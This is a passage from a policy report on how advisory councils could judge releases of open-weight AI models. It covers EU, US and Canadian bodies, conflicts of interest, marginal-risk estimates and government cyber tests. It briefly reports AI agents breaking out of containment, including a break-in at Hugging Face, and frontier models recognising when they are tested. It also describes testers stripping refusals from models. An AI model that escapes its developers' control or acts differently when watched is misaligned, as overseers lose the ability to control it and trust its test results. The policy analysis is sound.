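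The EU rules concern documents, but a council would usually learn more about an open-weight release from test results, and it doesn't need the weights to use them. In the Larkfield story, the government laboratory kept the model and the council received the findings, so the dangerous material stayed in one place with people trained to handle it. A law could entitle the council to receive such findings within a fixed number of days and to question the testers.

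### Publication and the duty to answer

Published advice is harder to ignore than private advice, and it lets outsiders check the reasoning and interested parties point out mistakes. But members may speak less frankly when their words will be public, and attackers can learn from a public warning which open-weight model to download.

The EU publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations unless that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's "strategic interests". The chair can call a hearing with outsiders if three members ask, and the EU publishes the hearing's conclusions too. The rules don't mention publishing qualified alerts. An alert might count as an opinion, or the AI Office might treat it as confidential correspondence, in which case the public would never learn that the experts had sent it.

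The first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dealt with the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. The Secretary-General backed it the same day, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief was fully public, and no government had to act on it. By contrast, a particular office must decide on the EU alert within two weeks, possibly without the public knowing. For an open-weight release, a council could publish its recommendation at once and withhold the technical details until defenders have had time to use them.

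The remaining choice is whether officials must answer the council's advice in writing. They could still reject the advice, but an official who ignored a warning would have to sign a written explanation, knowing that people may read it after something has gone wrong. The objections are that answers take time and that lawyers will make them bland. A council may also start to write advice that officials can easily accept, to improve its acceptance record.

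The EU's AI Office must give the panel a reason when it refuses a request for documents, but the European Commission's regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closed a qualified alert. The closed alert seems to need an explanation more, because it may have been the last chance to stop a release, while a refused request delays one piece of work. Writing a short reply within a few days of closing an alert would take the AI Office perhaps an afternoon.

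### The panel's record by November 2026

The Commission at first expected to depend heavily on the panel's alerts. The rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it would rely on the alerts in the meantime. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, described the panel as one of Europe's most influential digital bodies in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced its 60 choices on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel therefore had no members for ten of the twelve months when the Commission was supposed to rely on its alerts.

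The AI Office got its powers in August and used them within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information, one on safety and security and one on copyright and training data. On 9 October, the Commission held a special session with the AI Act's scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. The panel then contributed questions to further requests, which the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment.

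Neither that account, published on 25 November, nor the survey of EU enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a qualified alert. Since the rules don't clearly require publication, this is weaker evidence that none was sent than it would be for a body that publishes everything. If the panel sent none, the reason may be that newspapers had already reported the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI Office was already asking about them, so an alert would have added nothing new. The power is meant for dangers that the experts see first, and nobody yet knows how well it works for those.

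So far, the panel has had influence by helping officials ask better questions. This is less dramatic than issuing an alert, but it may be most of what such a body does. A council on open models could likewise help a laboratory ask better questions before it tests one.

### Balance and open meetings in American law

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 already settles some of these choices. It covers most groups of outsiders that advise the President or a federal agency, and it requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. An agency that filled a council on open-weight models entirely with people from closed-model companies would have trouble defending the choice. Agencies still have a lot of discretion in choosing members, because the law doesn't list the viewpoints that count and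 courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the rule.

The Act also requires the committee to keep minutes and meet in public, normally with at least 15 days' notice. Members of the public may submit statements. An agency can close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but it has to justify this in writing. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee can generally meet in private. For dangerous models, a subcommittee of a few members with security clearances could therefore read the test results, and the full council could then debate the recommendation in public. The risk is that the subcommittee would effectively make the decision and the full council would only confirm it.

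California's Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act applies to state bodies and would very probably have applied to the SB 1047 committee. It requires a body to give ten days' notice of a meeting, with an agenda, and to let the public comment on each item. A majority of members may not discuss the body's business privately through a chain of calls or emails. The body may hold closed sessions only for reasons listed in the Act.

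These rules work well for a committee that writes guidelines for harmless models. But a council that has to judge a release within three weeks would lose about half that time to the notice period, and it might have no lawful way to discuss a confidential test report. If the council is meant to warn about dangerous models, its founding statute should include a narrow exception to the rules, with a duty to publish a summary afterwards. The EU instead required the panel to publish its members' names, interests and opinions, without opening its meetings to the public.

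### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. President Biden had ordered its creation the previous October. The 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the heads of an airline and an oil company, the governor of Maryland, civil rights leaders and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford.

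Critics soon complained that the board lacked open-source developers. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, had no seat, and neither did any organisation that existed mainly to publish them. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said he had deliberately left out social media companies. If so, Meta was excluded for a reason unrelated to its models, but its absence still left open-source developers with less representation on the board.

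The complaint was fair, if slightly overstated. IBM's chief executive was a member, and IBM had founded an alliance for open AI with Meta. Nvidia also had an interest in open models. But no member depended on open release the way OpenAI and Anthropic depended on selling access to closed models. The board wasn't advising on release decisions, so this imbalance mattered less than it would on an open-source council. The same membership would be hard to defend if the board were advising on whether Larkfield may publish its weights.

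In November 2024 the department published the board's main product, a voluntary framework that divided responsibility for safe AI in infrastructure among cloud companies, model developers, infrastructure operators, governments and civil society. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees the same day, less than nine months after the board was announced.

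The board existed because of an executive order and a secretary's decision, so a new president and a new secretary could abolish it in a day, however well balanced its membership was. A council created by statute is harder to abolish.

### Seats for interests, and the EU forum

The advisory forum gives some idea of what a rule on balance achieves in a large body. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial ones, between small firms and others. The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to its *AI Advisory Forum*. ECNL, a civil society group with a member on the forum, counted 36 from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth, in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). It asked whether the forum would become another place for companies to lobby.

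The number doesn't quite prove imbalance, because the forum's academic members may also lack a commercial interest. In November the forum elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. This gives a minority of the members one of the two co-chairs.

The forum's late start may have hurt it more than its composition, because even a balanced council cannot influence rules that officials write before it meets. In April 2026, civil society groups complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that, seven months after applications closed, they could not find out when the forum would begin. ECNL says the forum therefore missed the work on several sets of guidelines in the first half of the year.

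Open-source interests are represented on the forum. Open Future (2026), a European group that works on open knowledge and open technology, announced that its representative Zuzanna Warso had joined. One seat in 174 is a much smaller share than the one in nine that open-source interests would have had on SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models, and the forum has no veto over regulations. But the forum can set up subgroups, and one on open models could include most of the members who know about them.

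### Canada's national council

On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney's office announced a 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence. It will advise on how Canada should deploy AI, including how to manage the risks, as Riehl reports in *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026). It will also help steer a national strategy to speed up adoption and build up Canadian AI companies. The council is therefore expected both to promote AI and to warn about its risks, and the choice of members leans towards promotion.

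Some members are researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI governance. Jordan Jacobs and Ajay Agrawal co-founded firms that invest in AI. Others come from banking, pensions and consulting. Patrick Pichette runs the government's new Digital Transformation Agency and Thomas Pitfield is a senator, so some of the "independent advice" that the Prime Minister's office promises will come from inside government.

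Riehl gives no rules on conflicts of interest or public meetings. For some members, a conflict could come from government funding rather than from a company. Valérie Pisano heads Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and Riehl links to an earlier BetaKit headline about Mila negotiating federal funding after taking on an open-source AI role. Riehl also links to a headline about LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation, receiving $300 million from Canada and Germany. Someone whose institute depends on a government may find it awkward to tell that government it is wrong, and rules written with companies in mind don't deal with this, though none of this suggests that Pisano or Bengio will give bad advice.

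Bengio also sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN panel. He is an obvious choice for each, and he can share what one body learns with the others. But if all three bodies agree about an open-weight release, a minister should not count that as three independent opinions.

### Members with something to gain

The people who know most about releasing open models are mostly people who release them, so it is hard to find expert members for an open-source council who have no conflict of interest. They know how quickly a modified copy spreads, which safeguards survive fine-tuning and what a delay costs a small firm, but they also gain from lenient advice. A company that sells access to a closed model gains from strict advice, because a delay keeps a free competitor off the market for a while. That company's engineers know a great deal about testing, so the council would lose expertise by excluding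 them.

Suppose three members of the council that considers Larkfield's model have conflicts of interest. One founded and runs a start-up whose product is built on Larkfield's previous model. Another works for a closed-model company that competes with Larkfield. The third is a professor whose students train their models on computing time donated by that competitor. Of the three interests, the founder's is the most obvious and the professor's the least. All three members may be sincere, and it's quite possible that the founder, who has spent years fixing other people's modified models, is the one who notices the danger.

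Recusal means a member with an interest in a decision takes no part in it. US federal law already requires this of many advisers. If an agency appoints members for their expertise, it treats them as temporary government employees, and they generally may not work on matters that affect their finances unless the agency grants a waiver. If it appoints them to represent an industry or a group, those restrictions mostly don't apply, because they are openly there to speak for its interests. A drafter should decide which kind of member the council has, so that the public doesn't mistake a representative who is mostly exempt from these restrictions for a neutral expert.

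Recusal works well when a member's interest concerns one company, but badly when the decision sets a precedent. Every open-weight developer gains if the council treats Larkfield leniently, so a strict recusal rule might exclude half the members and leave the decision to the people who know least. One compromise is to let members with an interest answer factual questions and then leave before the others debate and vote.

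The EU bars people from its panel if they work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or models and this could affect their independence. The Act counts someone who supplies a model "free of charge" as a provider, so the rule covers companies that publish open weights as well as those that sell closed access. An open-source council with this rule would have hardly any members who currently release open models, which would defeat much of the council's purpose.

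Even this strict rule leaves gaps. It applies only during a member's term, so it doesn't cover earlier jobs. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, are on the list in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Excluding them would have been a mistake, since few people outside the companies have seen a frontier developer from the inside. The rule also requires independence only from companies, not from the AI Office. The AI Office gave a lead scientific post to Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and the panel's list still included him in November. He may be very good at both jobs, but part of the panel's task is to tell the AI Office what it has missed.

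Limits on seats apply to the council's overall makeup, not to individual members. A law might provide that people who earn money from open models, and people who earn it from closed ones, may each hold no more than a fifth of the votes. Neither side could then win a vote without persuading members who have no stake. Sorting people into these groups is difficult because Google and OpenAI publish some open-weight models and keep their best ones closed, and an investor may own shares in both kinds of company. It may be easier to limit the total number of seats for people with any financial interest in AI developers, and to require that those seats include both people who earn money from open models and people who earn it from closed ones.

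Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but the weakest when used alone. The EU publishes every panel member's declaration of interests, which must include relevant interests of close family, and members have to update it when their circumstances change. Readers can then discount the advice accordingly, but they rarely have time to read 60 declarations, and a member who has declared an interest may feel free to act on it. Disclosure does more good if the council prints the relevant interests and the votes next to each recommendation. The minister who reads about Larkfield in May would then see on the same page that the founder wanted no delay and the competitor's employee wanted six months. Members of an open-source council should declare donated computing time and government grants as well as salaries and shares, because researchers in this field may depend on either.

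Another option is to divide roles as the EU does. Independent experts vote on the panel, people with interests speak through the forum, and the panel can question them at a hearing. A smaller government could do this within one council. It might have seven voting members with no current stake in any developer, who must consult a larger group of open-weight developers, closed-model engineers and users before advising on a release. At least two of the seven should have released an open model themselves, so that the council doesn't rely entirely on the people it consults to understand its subject.

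## Advising on whether a powerful model's weights should be released

A council with suitable members and powers still needs a method for judging whether the weights of a model like Larkfield's should be released, and no accepted method exists. According to *Beyond the Binary*, developers and governments have no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

In a reasonable procedure, the council first identifies a particular harm and the people who might cause it. It then chooses a baseline, such as closed models, open-weight models already available, or ordinary web search. A laboratory tests the model after modifying it as a determined user could. The council uses the results to estimate how much risk the release would add beyond that baseline, weighs this against the benefits, and recommends release, delay, staged access or withholding.

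### Estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed the framework for estimating marginal risk to explain why researchers kept disagreeing about the dangers of open models. Some researchers showed that a model gave accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and others answered that anyone could find the same information online. Both statements could be true, but the important question was how much more the model helped than the web already did.

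The framework has six steps. For Larkfield's model, the council might first identify the threat as criminal gangs that break into hospital networks and demand a ransom, and state what skills and money the gangs have. It would then establish how often such attacks succeed without open-weight models, and how well hospitals' current defences work. Next it would look for evidence that the release would add to the risk, and ask how easily hospitals could strengthen their defences in response. Finally, it would write down its assumptions and how uncertain it is.

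Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two harms and reached different conclusions. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable added risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Fine-tuned image models let people with no editing skills produce pictures of a specific person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop. A council should report on each harm separately, because a single verdict on the model would hide such differences.

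The researchers stated that their finding about software flaws depended on three assumptions: defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone who cites the finding today has to check whether those assumptions still hold.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, including the discussion of cyberattacks in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They found six of the seven analyses incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but can't show on its own that open models increased the risk.

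The framework can mislead a council whose members demand complete evidence of added risk before they advise caution. They will favour release whenever nobody has done the studies, and nobody has done them for a new model. Demanding complete evidence of safety would be just as mistaken, because members would then favour withholding the weights whenever the studies were missing. The framework doesn't specify who carries the burden of proof. A council might want to decide that for itself, since some of the framework's 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models.

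The researchers describe their work as "not a complete framework for making release decisions". It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### One model, two comparisons

The choice of comparison can reverse the advice, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the harm is ransom attacks on hospitals in the year after Larkfield's release, and each successful attack costs $5 million. If the weights are public, the council expects 16 successful attacks, or $80 million in expected harm.

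One member compares this with a world in which the gangs have only web search and older hacking tools, where the council would expect 10 successful attacks. Another points out that the gangs can already download several capable open-weight models, and with those the council would expect 15. The benefits, mostly to security firms and to hospitals themselves, need to be compared with the same baselines. They look larger compared with search and older tools than with models that people already have.

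| Compared with (all figures invented) | Expected harm without the release | Expected harm with it | Added harm | Added benefit | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and older tools | $50 million | $80 million | $30 million | $18 million | Don't release |
| Existing open-weight models | $75 million | $80 million | $5 million | $12 million | Release |

For a decision about Larkfield's model, the comparison with existing open-weight models is better. Those models will stay in circulation whatever Larkfield does, so this comparison reflects what will happen if the company holds back. The comparison with search shows whether open-weight AI as a whole has made hospitals less safe. A minister needs to know that when setting the budget for hospital security, but it is a poor reason to stop a single release.

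The better comparison is also hard to estimate. In this example, the advice changes if the expected harm without the release falls below $68 million. If existing models would lead to 13 successful attacks instead of 15, the release adds $15 million of harm, which is more than its benefit. No laboratory test can distinguish 13 attacks a year from 15. The council should therefore publish the point at which its advice would change, so that the minister can see how close the decision was.

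Rare disasters make this worse. If the release also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that does $20 billion of damage, expected harm rises by another $20 million. That is enough to reverse the advice again, and it depends entirely on a probability that the members have more or less guessed. Reporting such a risk on its own line would be more honest than including it only in the total.

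The council would have to make a third comparison if Larkfield might instead offer the model only through its own service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because people also get around the safeguards on closed models. The council would have to estimate how many attacks the closed service would assist and how much of the benefit would remain without public weights.

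### Small additions that mount up

Comparing each release with existing open-weight models has a weakness, because each model the council approves becomes part of the comparison for the next one. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. For example, if ten releases each raise the risk by 10%, it ends up about 2.6 times as high.

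Two simultaneous releases can cause the same problem. Suppose Larkfield and a rival are both about to publish equally capable models. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds little because the other's is coming anyway, but a council that considered the two together would find that they add a lot.

This objection is sound, but it shows that somebody has to watch the whole series of releases, not that the estimate for any single release is wrong. Withholding the tenth model would prevent only the last small increase, and the public would lose the whole benefit of that model. The developer who happens to come tenth could also fairly ask why it should be restricted because of the previous nine.

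Alongside its advice on each model, a council could report once a year how much risk open-weight models had added since a fixed date, say 1 January 2025. If the total passed a limit agreed beforehand, the council would advise stricter conditions for all later releases at that level of capability. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold for release.

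### Testing what a determined user would have

A laboratory can test a closed model with the same filters and monitoring that will be in place for customers. With an open-weight model, it has to consider what the model could do after someone modifies it. Publishing the weights gives access at the same time to all four kinds of people who, according to Tse and colleagues, might try to modify the model: ordinary users who rely on other people's tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the original developer.

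The laboratory therefore needs the weights. It should remove the model's refusals, train it further on material relevant to the harm, and give it the software tools an attacker would use. If the unmodified model performs poorly on harmful tasks, that is weak evidence of safety, because it may have refused to try. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. They recommend repeating the relevant tests after any significant change to the training data, the model's tools or the release plan.

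Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most safeguards built into a model, including attempts to make it forget dangerous knowledge, do not survive this treatment. They also warn that tests can overstate how durable such methods are. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models, co-wrote their framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI. Z.ai has little to gain from admitting that its safeguards don't last, so the admission deserves some weight.

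A more durable defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In recent studies, models trained this way resisted later tampering far better than models that developers had patched after training, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information, for instance by giving the model a document to work from. When estimating the risk of a release, a council could reasonably ignore the model's refusals and give the developer some credit for filtering the data.

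### What open-weight models could do by 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattack skills. The paper covers two models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, the hardest of which would usually need someone with ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated company networks to see how far each could carry an attack without help.

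GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6, released in February. In one of the simulated attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This delay is called the capability lag.

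DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but weaker on the simulated network, where it did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that had never been at the frontier. AISI estimated that a long run on the network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, and may not mind using the weaker model.

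The safeguards on these models hardly slowed the testers, who easily got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals. But the simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

A developer's own figures can make a model look more advanced than broader tests do. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, which was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed the same model six to seven months behind the best closed models on a broader index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Both may be right, since a model can excel at one skill that its developer trained it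 for. A council that had only Z.ai's announcement would have thought the model had caught up with the best closed ones.

The most capable closed models have kept improving. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had taken over a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had not planted a route for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons to treat the result with caution: the network had no human defenders, the testers had switched off one of its security features, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

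OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. That is a guess, and AISI says it can't predict from its July results whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made after February.

The evidence on biology is less direct. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that frontier models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory. It estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months overall. If that gap applied to biology, open-weight models would have reached a similar level during 2026. But the gap may be different in biology, and AISI warns against using its cyber tests to draw conclusions about other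 capabilities.

Good answers are also not enough to make a weapon, because somebody still has to obtain materials and do skilled physical work. The council would therefore have its weakest evidence about the field where the worst case is most severe. It could ask the laboratory to test open-weight models in biology directly, after removing their safeguards. Until then, it should say plainly that its estimate rests on closed models.

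### From an estimate to a recommendation

Benefits are as hard to measure as risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that people facing this uncertainty tend to lean on whichever issue they already care about most. A council can limit this tendency by deciding which benefits it will consider before it sees the test results. It should ask whether each benefit requires public weights. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers needs them, but a start-up that wants a good writing assistant could probably manage with access through Larkfield's service.

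A council should advise release when even a modified copy of the model would add little harm. Tse and colleagues call this the green zone and would still ask the developer for documentation and some monitoring after release.

A delay makes sense if somebody will use the time. Software companies can repair flaws in weeks, so a council might advise Larkfield to wait until the makers of hospital software have fixed the flaws its model exploits. The advice should name who has work to do, their deadline, and what will happen if they miss it, so that the delay does more than postpone the same decision.

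Staged access lets some people use the model before others. If Larkfield runs the model on its own computers and lets network defenders send it requests, it can still cut off their access, but if it gives approved users the weights, one of those users may leak them. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as proof that restrictions on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. A council should therefore treat sharing the weights with a large group as close to full release.

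The council should advise withholding the weights when the model could cause harms that nobody expects to be able to defend against soon, most obviously a pandemic. The developer can still sell access to the model as a closed service, so the public need not lose every benefit. The council should set a date to review its advice, because better defences or newer models may change the balance of harms and benefits.

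Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how staged access can work. The company first let selected security partners use the model in controlled conditions, and released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. A researcher at Concordia AI said in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay to open weights on safety grounds.

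Two weeks may have been too short. Z.ai's register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source software projects, or about nine per project, and volunteers maintain many such projects. A council advising Z.ai could have asked how many of the serious flaws the maintainers had fixed, and tied the release to that number.

The right advice on the same model may also differ from place to place. Tse and colleagues would judge a model's capability against a society's ability to withstand the harm it could cause, so the acceptable level of capability rises as defences improve. This is sensible, and it gives a government a way to make later releases safer without changing the weights. It also leaves a lot to judgement, since their framework offers no formula for weighing capability against defences.

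### The NTIA inquiry of 2024

The closest thing to a completed exercise of this kind is an inquiry by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights and to report back with recommendations. The task went to NTIA, which also had to consult the Secretary of State. In February 2024 the agency published its questions in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. It received 332 comments and held two public events.

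NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the resulting report, counts a risk as marginal only if it passes three tests. The risk must be greater with open weights than with a closed model. It must also exceed what other technologies, such as search engines or smaller AI models, already pose. And it must come from future releases, adding to the risk from models whose weights are already public. NTIA applies the same tests to benefits.

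The last test takes existing open models as given, so it lets small additions to risk accumulate as described above. NTIA partly guarded against this by saying that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe one, but it offered no method for measuring the total risk.

In July 2024 NTIA wrote that no model available at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords. These findings describe models from more than two years ago, so they aren't evidence about GLM-5.3.

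NTIA's definition of the models it was studying also soon became outdated. The president's order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, the number of weights). By the time NTIA reported, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was beating the 70-billion-parameter version of the older Llama 2 on several tests. The agency acknowledged the problem and recommended that officials also consider the training data, the tasks a model can perform and the number of people using it.

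The report's advice was that the government should not restrict open weights yet. The evidence didn't show that restrictions were warranted, nor that they never would be. NTIA instead wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if a threshold was crossed. It also argued that a ban would itself hold back research that could show whether the models were dangerous. (By August 2026 the federal government's voluntary safety reviews apparently excluded open-weight models altogether, as MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports.)

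An NTIA appendix illustrates how a threshold might work. Officials would track how much training a person needs to make a particular weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. If only someone with a specialised doctorate could make the weapon, and only with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, officials would do nothing. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make it with legally unrestricted materials, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA left the real thresholds to specialists.

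The appendix is probably the most useful part for a council. It describes danger in terms of what a person could do, which will go out of date more slowly than a parameter count. It also shows that members may recommend something other than a rule about weights. If an amateur lacks only one scarce chemical to make a weapon, the government may do better to control the chemical's sale.

NTIA's advice to monitor risks and not yet restrict releases was defensible given what it knew in 2024, but its report identifies a serious weakness in that position. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. The advice also depends on good monitoring, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

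### Nine months against four to seven

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and NTIA (2024) issued its recommendations nine months later, on 30 July. That is fairly quick for a public inquiry into a new technology, but too slow for a decision about a particular capability.

Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous new skill on 1 January, and the government orders an inquiry the same day. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, as AISI has estimated, one would match the skill between 1 May and 1 August. An inquiry at NTIA's pace would publish its questions around 30 April and its advice on 1 October, two to five months after the match. With the longer lag of six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025, the advice would arrive between three months after the match and one month before it.

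NTIA called the time open models take to catch up with closed ones the "policymaking runway". It recommended that the government keep measuring this interval and use the capabilities of closed models as an early warning. A team assembled to write a single report can't do this, because it has usually moved on by the time the next model appears.

Now suppose a laboratory routinely tests every leading closed model and a standing council has already agreed its thresholds. The laboratory reports on the new skill by 1 February, and the council advises the minister by 15 February. That leaves two and a half to five and a half months before an open-weight model is likely to catch up. Hospitals can use the time to repair their networks. Developers of open-weight models learn early that their next release will be examined more closely, and can plan for it.

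The council needs to set its thresholds before the model exists. Suppose it had decided a year earlier to meet within five days whenever a modified open-weight model broke into the laboratory's practice network on more than a fifth of its attempts. Larkfield's model, which gets in on a third, would trigger a meeting. Members wouldn't have to argue about whether the result was bad enough to discuss, and those who wanted Larkfield to succeed couldn't raise the threshold after seeing its score. Larkfield would also have known the rule and could have run a similar test before it announced a date.

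A threshold like this should prompt a discussion rather than decide the outcome, because tests go out of date. In April 2026 a closed model completed AISI's 32-step attack for the first time. By December AISI had built harder networks, and two models had beaten the hardest. A threshold tied to the old test would eventually flag every new model and become useless. The council should review its thresholds whenever leading models start to pass a test every time, and publish the reasons for any change so that nobody suspects it of favouritism.

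Governments already do some of this. On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer, had announced that it would release the weights about a week later, at the end of the month. A week is enough time to warn the people who run important networks, but not enough for them to repair much. When a government can't delay a foreign release, most of the useful work has to happen earlier, when a closed model first shows the same capability.

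Standing monitoring relies on closed models reaching a dangerous capability before open ones, as they have in AISI's cyber tests. Some specialised tools for designing proteins or DNA are much smaller than the models that NTIA studied, and a university group might publish one with no closed predecessor. In that case, the council would get no warning from the lag between closed and open models. It would need to ask developers of such tools to notify it before release, and keep a few biologists on call to examine one at short notice.

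## Guidance and support for developers of less dangerous open models

Most developers of open models will never need a minister to consider their release. They typically take a model that somebody else has published, train it a little further and upload the result. Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, has 151,448 such derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A reviewer spending an hour on each would need about 75 years of full-time work. A council can therefore help these developers mainly by telling them what to check for themselves, and by recommending that the government pay for some of those checks.

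### Guidelines a small team can follow

Another invented company, Tarnside, has three employees, who have adapted a public model to summarise hospital discharge notes. The council's guidelines could start with a screening test that takes Tarnside an afternoon. The company fills in a form stating which model it started from, how much computing its own training took, whether the training data included material on pathogens or on breaking into computers, and what tools the model can operate. It then sends the weights to a government laboratory, which removes the model's refusals, tests the new model and the original on an automated set of hazardous tasks, and compares the scores.

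The laboratory should keep the tasks private, because some are dangerous to publish and a public set would soon end up in training data. The computing can be cheap, as AISI's runs with V4-Pro showed, but Tarnside lacks the expertise and the test material. A government can supply both once for everyone.

The pass mark depends on how many false alarms the laboratory can afford. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers submit 1,000 models a year and five are dangerous. If a test catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 54 models go on to fuller testing, 50 of them harmless. At $20,000 each, the fuller tests cost about $1.1 million a year, and one dangerous model still gets through. A stricter pass mark might catch the fifth, but if it flagged 20% of the harmless models, the cost would rise to about $4 million. The government should probably pay for the fuller tests,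 since a start-up charged $20,000 for a false alarm might not submit its next model.

The fuller test can resemble the one for a powerful model but cover only the field that raised the concern. The developer keeps the weights private until the result is known.

A council can base its documentation guidance on existing work. The Linux Foundation's *Model Openness Framework* (2024) grades releases by how much the developer publishes, and even its lowest grade calls for evaluation results and descriptions of the model and data. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project lets developers digitally sign their files so that users can check that nobody has altered them. Neither shows whether a model is dangerous, so the council would want to add the date and result of the screening test. It should also ask developers to report ordinary failures. If Tarnside's summaries leave out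 a drug allergy once in 400 notes, that is far more likely to hurt a patient than any information about weapons the model could provide.

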